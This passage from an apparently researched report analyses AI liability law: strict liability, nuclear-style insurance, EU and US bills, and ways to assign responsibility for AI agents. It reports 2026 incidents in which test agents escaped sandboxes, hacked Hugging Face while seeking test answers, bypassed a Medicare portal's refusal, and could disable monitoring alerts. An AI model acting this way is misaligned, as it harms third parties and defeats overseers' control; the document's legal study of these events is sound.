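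Unlike MacPherson, William Greenman did not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A piece of wood had flown out of his home power tool and struck him on the forehead. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, if it sold the product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it for defects. He reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the injured person can do little to protect himself. Greenman still had to prove a defect, which remains difficult when suing over software whose failures nobody can fully explain.

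*MacPherson* came 74 years after *Winterbottom*, and *Greenman* came another 47 years later. Drake argues that law professors and state judges led the change, deliberately setting precedents aside, and that it provoked manufacturers into a long campaign for legislation to limit their liability. A court that suddenly made AI developers strictly liable might provoke the same reaction. A legislature could take account of objections before changing the law.

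### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts do impose strict liability for a few activities, whether or not there is a defective product. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises case law in volumes called Restatements. Its 1977 volume gives six factors for deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

- whether it carries a high risk of some harm;
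- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care can't eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- how far its danger outweighs its value to the community.

Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger, which can hurt the neighbours no matter how careful its owner is.

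The comparison fits some of the factors. Training frontier models is uncommon, and no developer can guarantee how a model will behave. But a judge who looked at use rather than training would find the activity common. The factor about place makes little sense for software that people can use anywhere. The first two factors require evidence that the risk is high or the likely harm is great, so a plaintiff may again have to prove a probability nobody has measured.

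A court might reject a strict liability claim by following a 1990 decision about a chemical spill near Chicago. A railway car had leaked thousands of gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, and the railway that ran the yard sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage such care. An AI developer could use the same reasoning for an accident caused by a missed test or a leaked password. The argument would be weaker if the developer had followed every known procedure and the model had still caused the harm.

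Courts can also move an activity off the list. Flying was once on it, and in the 1920s and 1930s more than twenty states made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. As flying became common and safer, many states went back to negligence. Strict liability for AI could likewise be temporary, and a legislature could set a review date in the statute.

### Which company should pay

The company that trains an AI model, the one that builds a product on it, and the one that uses the product may all contribute to the same accident. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible company, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. If a court finds a developer 70% responsible for a $100 million loss and its customer 30% responsible, the victim can collect the full $100 million from the developer even if the customer is bankrupt.

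The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. All the frontier developers in a model's chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, while businesses and universities that use the model would be exempt. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which lets anyone modify them. These companies would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A second model bill from the institute, on product liability, would also hold distributors and businesses liable for their contributions.

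Exempting users from liability puts the cost on the company most able to change the model, but it also gives users less reason to be careful. A hospital that connects a chatbot to its drug-dispensing system without testing it should probably bear some of the cost.

The developers, by contrast, have used contracts to shift liability away from themselves. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract between two companies can't remove an injured third party's rights, but it can determine which company finally pays. Both of the institute's bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

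The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. This treats the developer like the maker of a bank robber's getaway car. The analogy is reasonable when someone uses AI to forge a letter, but it fits less well if the developer knew its model's answers could help someone build a weapon and was the only company able to block them.

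### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the fullest example of a government setting who pays for harm, the limit on their liability and the insurance together. Congress opened the industry to private firms in 1954, when insurers had no accident record from which to calculate premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance.

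The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. Insurers supplied it through pools, in which many companies each took a small share of the risk. The government promised another $500 million, and Congress capped liability for an accident at $560 million. The cover extended to suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims could claim from one fund. Under a 1966 amendment, operators have to give up defences based on lack of fault after a serious accident, which makes the system work much like strict liability.

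In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. Each large plant now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $16 billion. Above that, victims have no right to payment from the industry, and Congress has committed to deciding what further help to give. The largest test so far was Three Mile Island, where the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

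Critics call the cap a subsidy. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $200 billion accident. With a $16 billion cap, $184 billion would fall on victims or taxpayers, so the operator avoids an expected cost of $1.84 million a year. It therefore has less reason to spend money on safety, and nuclear power looks cheaper than it is. If the probability were 1 in 10,000, the subsidy would be $18.4 million a year, so its size depends on the probability of an accident, which is also the unknown in the Hand test. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy came to less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

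Defenders of the American cap reply that a company can't pay more than it owns. Japanese law puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the 2011 Fukushima accident the operator, Tepco, could not pay, and the government had to create a fund to keep compensation payments going. By 2016 officials put the total cost, including the clean-up, at 21.5 trillion yen. The American cap, by contrast, comes with $16 billion promised in advance.

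The reply justifies requiring a fund but does less to justify the cap, since Congress could have required the same insurance and still let victims pursue the operator's other assets. The best argument for the cap is that without it, utilities would not have built reactors. Whether the reactors were worth a subsidy depends on how much the country needed them.

European governments have divided the cost in a similar way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers under the Paris Convention system: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member governments together.

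### Weil's punitive damages

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier. When a smaller accident of a related kind gets to court, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's actual loss.

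Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident it could pay for, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe it could not. The expected uncollectable harm is $10 trillion divided by 1,000,000, or $10 million. The developer will face a lawsuit in only one case in 1,000, so the court must charge 1,000 times the $10 million, or $10 billion, in punitive damages. Before it acts, the developer then faces an expected charge of $10 million, equal to the expected uncollectable harm.

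The calculation requires a court to know how likely the catastrophe was. If the probability was 1 in 100,000,000 rather than 1 in 1,000,000, the correct sum falls from $10 billion to $100 million. Uncertainty about the probability here affects how much the developer owes, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more, whereas in a negligence case it affects whether the developer pays at all.

US law also creates obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil concedes that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. But a statute couldn't simply override a constitutional limit, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the accident caused $50 million of damage,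 punitive damages of nine times that would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil's formula requires.

Another problem is that developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers makes lawsuits less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the model could help an attacker disable a power grid. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. He accepts that his proposal would work badly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, or if developers expected that to happen.

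A government could tax the risk instead of waiting for an accident. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* includes risk-based taxes among the tools for controlling catastrophes. In the example above, a $10 million tax would give the developer the same incentive as the $10 billion award. It wouldn't require a lawsuit or a company able to pay $10 billion, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of an accident.

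People who agree that liability is useful still disagree about how much to rely on it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) reports that Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil answers that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers create risks for people outside the company. He has a good case where small accidents are common and resemble the large ones. For a catastrophe without such warnings, his own concession supports the other side, because a regulator can require safeguards before anything has gone wrong.

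### Compulsory insurance for AI

Besides making money available for compensation, insurance can influence a developer before an accident. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford. This would help when the developer's own managers were overconfident.

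Nuclear insurance offers some encouragement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that the American pool makes considerable efforts to price the risk at each reactor site, and that the business has been profitable. But policy limits protect the insurers from the worst losses. An insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it has little reason to study what would make an accident that much worse.

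AI may also be harder to insure than reactors. A flaw in one reactor usually causes an accident at one site, while a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Some insurers are already cautious. In January 2026, standard optional clauses for excluding generative AI from general business liability policies became available to insurers in the United States.

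*AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that a panel at a Congressional Internet Caucus event discussed compulsory insurance modelled on Price-Anderson. The nuclear fund can provide $16 billion because about 95 reactors contribute. If five AI companies had to provide the same amount, each would owe $3.2 billion after a competitor's accident. The largest could afford that, and the risk of owing it would give them a strong reason to care about each other's safety, but it could also keep smaller companies out of the market.

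A government could offer limited liability as a reward instead of giving it to everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to grant developers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity could make companies more open about failures, but it would also remove the threat of a lawsuit, so the audits would have to be good enough to replace that threat.

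### The law in the European Union

The EU has chosen strict liability for defective products and extended it to software. Member states must write its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly includes AI systems, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and destroyed data. The 1985 directive it replaces let governments cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new one has no such cap.

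A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

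The directive still lets a producer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has chosen to exclude this defence. The victim of an unforeseeable failure in a new technology may therefore get nothing. AI developers might struggle to use the defence for dangerous answers or false statements, since researchers have documented both for years.

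The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people suing over a company's fault, mainly by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on negligence, including many for losses that the product directive doesn't cover, still fall under the national laws of the 27 member states.

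### The bills in the United States

Congress had not enacted a general AI liability law by the start of December 2026, though several bills would change that. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways victims can get compensation in the near term.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product by defining it as one. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. A plaintiff alleging defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, she would not have to show this if the design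 was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which critics consider unfair to companies that could not have known the rule.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, published in March 2026, combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Developers could have to pay for financial loss and damage to reputation as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Another Senate draft combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state AI laws, so its effect on victims would depend partly on which state claims survived.

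Two proposals from October 2026 respond to AI agents that broke into computer systems without being instructed to. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This is close to a negligence standard, with criminal penalties added. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

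Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for AI safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for AI liability rules and a government power to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

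## Assigning responsibility for the acts of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching websites and running programs, without a person approving each one. When an agent harms someone in a way its developer never asked for, a court has to decide who is responsible. In 2026, agents from two AI companies entered other organisations' computers without permission, and governments and courts are now dealing with the results.

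### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to tests of this kind. OpenAI had authorised the test but not access to outside systems, and it describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement,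 and California sued OpenAI in November.

Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had set up these tests incorrectly. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was examining both companies, but his November lawsuit names only OpenAI.

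In the third case, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in June for an internal test. After an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused it some information, the agent got in anyway and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government reviewed the incident and plans new legislation, but the police have not opened an investigation.

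### Intent, foreseeability and contract

Computer crime offences usually require a human who acted intentionally. US federal law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The main Australian offence requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised.

A company has no mind, so courts look for intent among the people who work for it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments, and treated the managers' intent as the company's. No OpenAI employee is known to have intended the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents carried it out, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent cannot be applied straightforwardly to AI systems.

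An earlier case about runaway software helps only a little. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers far faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the United States. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required him to intend only the unauthorised access, not the damage. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had put its models in an environment meant to keep them out.

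Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI's staff deliberately avoided learning of an intrusion, which US courts can treat as knowing about it. They would have to show that an employee believed an intrusion was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Carelessly missing a warning would not be enough for a conviction, but it would be useful evidence in a negligence case.

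Negligence does not require intent, but the harm must have been foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that called the July attack evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". California's complaint, by contrast, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

California has the better argument about Hugging Face. A plaintiff normally has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. OpenAI tested these models because it thought they might be able to hack, and it did so with reduced safeguards. It would be harder to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the Medicare intrusion, which happened a month earlier and began with a request for spending figures. After July, developers will find it hard to claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

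Hugging Face might still lose a negligence case because of the type of harm it suffered. American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

Contract law deals more easily with acts that no person approved. Most US states have adopted a uniform statute under which software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms, so a company whose program orders a thousand chairs generally has to pay for them. But OpenAI's contracts with its customers can't limit the claims of an outsider whose computers the agents enter.

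### Six ways to assign responsibility

Judges and scholars have several older doctrines to borrow from, and some newer proposals. Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, they would work roughly as follows:

| Approach | Who would pay | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Resulting incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability for employees | OpenAI | The agents' acts would be wrongful if employees had done them in the course of their work | Supervise agents and limit what they can reach |
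| Keeper's liability for animals | Whoever controlled the agents, here OpenAI | The agents escaped and did harm, and perhaps that OpenAI knew they were dangerous | Contain the agents |
| Product defect | The company that made or sold the model | The model was a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Improve the design of models before selling them |
| Strict liability of the developer | OpenAI | The model caused the harm | Spend more on safety and run fewer risky activities |
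| Legal duties on the AI ("law-following AI") | OpenAI, but only under some additional rule | The agents broke a legal duty | Design agents that refuse to act illegally |
| Legal personhood | The AI, if it owned anything | The AI broke a legal duty | Depends on whether the AI has something to lose |

### Employees and animals

An employer has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employee's disobedience has not always excused the employer, so a company might not be excused because its AI agents disobeyed instructions. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship in a Brooklyn dry dock turned some valves on the dock wall. The dock flooded and the ship slid off its supports. Nobody had told him to touch the valves, and he was not serving any purpose of his employer,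 the government. Judge Henry Friendly still held the government liable, because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and its crew there.

OpenAI's connection to the July attack looks closer than that, because the sailor was returning from a night out, whereas the agents were working on the test OpenAI had set them. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would let them pass. It is also a characteristic risk of running a hacking test that the agents will try to cheat by hacking.

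The main objection is that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. An AI agent has no legal duty of care, so strictly speaking it can't be negligent, and there is no wrong for which the company could be liable. A court could answer this objection by asking whether a human employee would have committed a wrong by doing the same thing. That would be clear for a break-in, but harder to decide for an act that only software could perform, such as placing thousands of small trades in a second.

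The law on animals avoids this problem because nobody has to show that the animal did wrong. In *May v. Burdett* (1846), an English court held that a woman bitten by a monkey could recover from its owner without showing that he was careless, because he knew the monkey tended to bite. For wild animals such as tigers, courts came to presume that the keeper knew of the danger. For dogs and other domestic animals, the older common-law rule required the victim to prove that the keeper knew, although many American states now have stricter statutes on dog bites.

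If a court treated experimental models like tigers, OpenAI would have to pay for the harm they did after escaping. If it treated them like dogs, the case would depend on what OpenAI knew before July, and the missed warnings that Axios describes would become central. Under the dog rule, a developer could reduce its liability by monitoring its models less, because it would then know less about their dangerous tendencies. The tiger rule is therefore better suited to models that developers test with reduced safeguards.

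A developer trains its model and chooses how to restrict it, whereas nobody designs a tiger. This difference is a reason to make developers at least as responsible as zookeepers, though critics can cite it against the comparison. The comparison works less well once a developer has sold access to an agent, because the customer running it might then count as the keeper, even though the developer knows far more about how it behaves. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

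### Product defects and strict liability

Product liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. California's Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a new car suddenly swerved and hit another vehicle. Hugging Face would therefore not need to have bought anything from OpenAI to bring a product liability claim.

However, the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. Product liability generally covers goods that a company sells or supplies to others, and the new EU directive also covers products that reach the market. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, pleading strict liability and negligence among other claims (PPC Land, 2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the state treats ChatGPT as a product, but ChatGPT is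 on general release. A legislature could extend product liability to internal testing, but it would then be regulating how companies do research. The idea of a defective product would contribute little there, because an experimental model is expected to have faults that its developer has not found yet.

Strict liability of the developer, covered in general in the previous section, would fill this gap. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's models caused its losses. The strongest objection in this case is that the harm came from a safety test. If developers have to pay for accidents during testing but not after release, they have a reason to test less. Applying the same rule to both stages would answer this objection. A developer that skipped a test would still have to pay if the released model broke into someone's computers, and it would save money by testing in a more secure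 environment.

OpenAI could also point out that Hugging Face's software had security flaws, and many states would reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault. A reduction seems fair if the victim ignored a known problem. But attackers get in through flaws, so if courts reduced the award for every flaw, most victims would not recover their full losses.

### Law-following AI

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. Agents must obey the law even when their employer tells them to break it. A removal worker who steals a piano on his boss's orders can go to prison, so he has a reason to refuse. An AI agent can't be punished this way, and it will refuse only if its developer has designed it to.

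In a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues proposed "law-following AI". As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal, AI agents would have a general obligation to obey the law and would be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people they work for. O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on the history of agency law, which courts developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty stops employers from profiting from illegal acts by delegating them.

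Under this proposal, OpenAI's agents would have had a duty to stay out of Hugging Face's systems. But the agents own nothing, so Hugging Face would need another rule to make OpenAI pay. Employer's liability is the obvious candidate, and it fits the proposal well because an AI agent that can break a legal duty can commit a wrong for which its developer could be held liable.

One objection is that a model may only appear to comply. California notes in its complaint that OpenAI found agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer that trained its agents to obey the law would still need a way to check that the training had worked. A legal duty would at least give testers a definite standard.

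Another objection is that laws written for people may allow things that are harmful when software does them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives the example of large numbers of agents learning to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Legislators would therefore also have to keep amending the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

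The proposal is also less useful in the Hugging Face case, because a developer measuring how well a model can hack has to let it attempt things it would normally refuse. During such a test, secure containment matters more than the model's willingness to obey the law. The proposal is more useful for an agent with an ordinary assignment, like the one researching Australian medical spending. That agent could have stopped when the portal denied it access and reported that the figures were unavailable.

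### Legal personhood

Companies are legal persons, which means they can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A legislature could give some AI systems the same status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it.

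The main worry is that legal personhood for AI agents would shield developers from liability. Suppose a developer sets up its agent as a separate legal person with $1 million, and the agent causes $100 million of damage. If victims can sue only the agent, $99 million of the damage goes uncompensated and the developer keeps everything else it owns.

Shipping provides a real example. American courts have long let claimants sue a ship itself and have it sold to pay them. An 1851 statute lets the owner limit many claims to the ship's value after the accident plus the payments due for the voyage. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, that limit came to about $92,000, mostly from its lifeboats and fares, while claims in the United States exceeded $16 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the ship's owner could use the American limit, and the claimants eventually settled for $664,000.

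In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

Supporters of personhood can reply that an AI's liability need not replace its developer's. A statute could let victims claim from both, or could require each AI person to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do. Either safeguard would protect victims better, but most of the protection would come from the developer or the insurer. Personhood alone would add little to Hugging Face's chances of compensation. It would also be hard to decide whom to sue, since the attack involved hundreds of agents running on several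 models.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI systems limited rights. They consider future systems whose long-term goals conflict with human ones. In their analysis, humans and such systems would each be better off disabling the other than waiting to be disabled, even though both would prefer peace. They would let these systems own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, so that both sides could gain from trade and would lose those gains by attacking.

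A simple example shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better:

| | Both leave each other alone | One attacks, the other does not | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 2 each | 3 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 1 each |
| With trade | 4 each | 3 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 1 each |

Without trade, a side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side keeps the peace and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. With trade, a side that expects peace gets 4 by keeping it and only 3 by attacking, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Rights can therefore make peace stable, but they don't guarantee it.

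Critics can object that an AI able to accumulate property would become more powerful and might later gain more from attacking than from trading. Salib and Goldstein's answer depends on trade remaining valuable to the AI for a long time, which nobody can yet verify. Their argument also has little bearing on the July attack, because the agents were trying to pass a test and there is no sign that the prospect of owning or losing property would have affected what they did.

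For cases like Hugging Face, employer's liability and the tiger rule are the most promising approaches. Either would make the company that ran the agents pay, without requiring a court to decide what the agents intended.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

No court has yet had to choose between these approaches. Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that he also said Hugging Face lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

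Playtech describes the first lawsuit over the attack, filed by a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The group, which was not a victim of the attack, wants a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to stop its technology from accessing other people's computers without permission. It relies on California's computer-access statute, which it says it can enforce through the state's unfair competition law. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, argues that the law should not stop applying merely because an AI system did the act. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

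The group may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to counter a threat to its existing mission. If the case goes ahead, the court may have to decide whether a company "knowingly" accesses a computer when only its agents do so.

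California's own suit, filed on 16 November 2026, largely avoids that question by focusing on what OpenAI's people did. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under the unfair competition law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

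American courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older houses because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply public nuisance law to a manufacturer's marketing of opioid painkillers. The California precedent helps Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, but much of the harm he fears from AI agents has not happened yet, whereas the lead paint was already in people's homes.

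According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has acknowledged that agents it was testing escaped its control more than 80 times. That figure counts escapes, not successful attacks, and OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the suit. The complaint also describes "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which sounds more alarming than Australian ministers' description of the Medicare statistics portal.

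The state wants court-ordered safety changes, the profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The safety changes probably matter more than the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation.

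OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the allegations. Reuters reports that several other attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models.

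ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian government taskforce considered whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but the police's answer does not establish that.

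On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one of them is for officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011, which makes a company guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. For AI, prosecutors would no longer have to find a person who intended the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", comparing the excuse to one made by a person with a gun.

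The government also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties and to require AI companies to report incidents. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 but has not yet said whether it will include the new offence.

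## Requiring permission before the harms are known

The liability rules in the last two sections make somebody pay after an accident. A government can instead require people to get permission before they build, sell or use a new machine. Officials must then decide what evidence of safety to demand when there have been few or no accidents to learn from.

### Forms of advance control

Most real systems combine several of these forms:

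| Form | How it works | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An official examines each machine at set intervals | An examiner can find the fault, such as a cracked boiler |
| Licensing | Nobody may build, sell or operate the machine without approval, and the applicant supplies the evidence | The harm would be serious and hard to undo, and a test can reveal it |
| Moratorium | All work of a certain kind stops for a time | Few people do the work, and a short delay could answer a definite question |
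| Containment matched to hazard | More dangerous work needs stronger barriers | The harm would come from an escape, and experts can at least rank the dangers |
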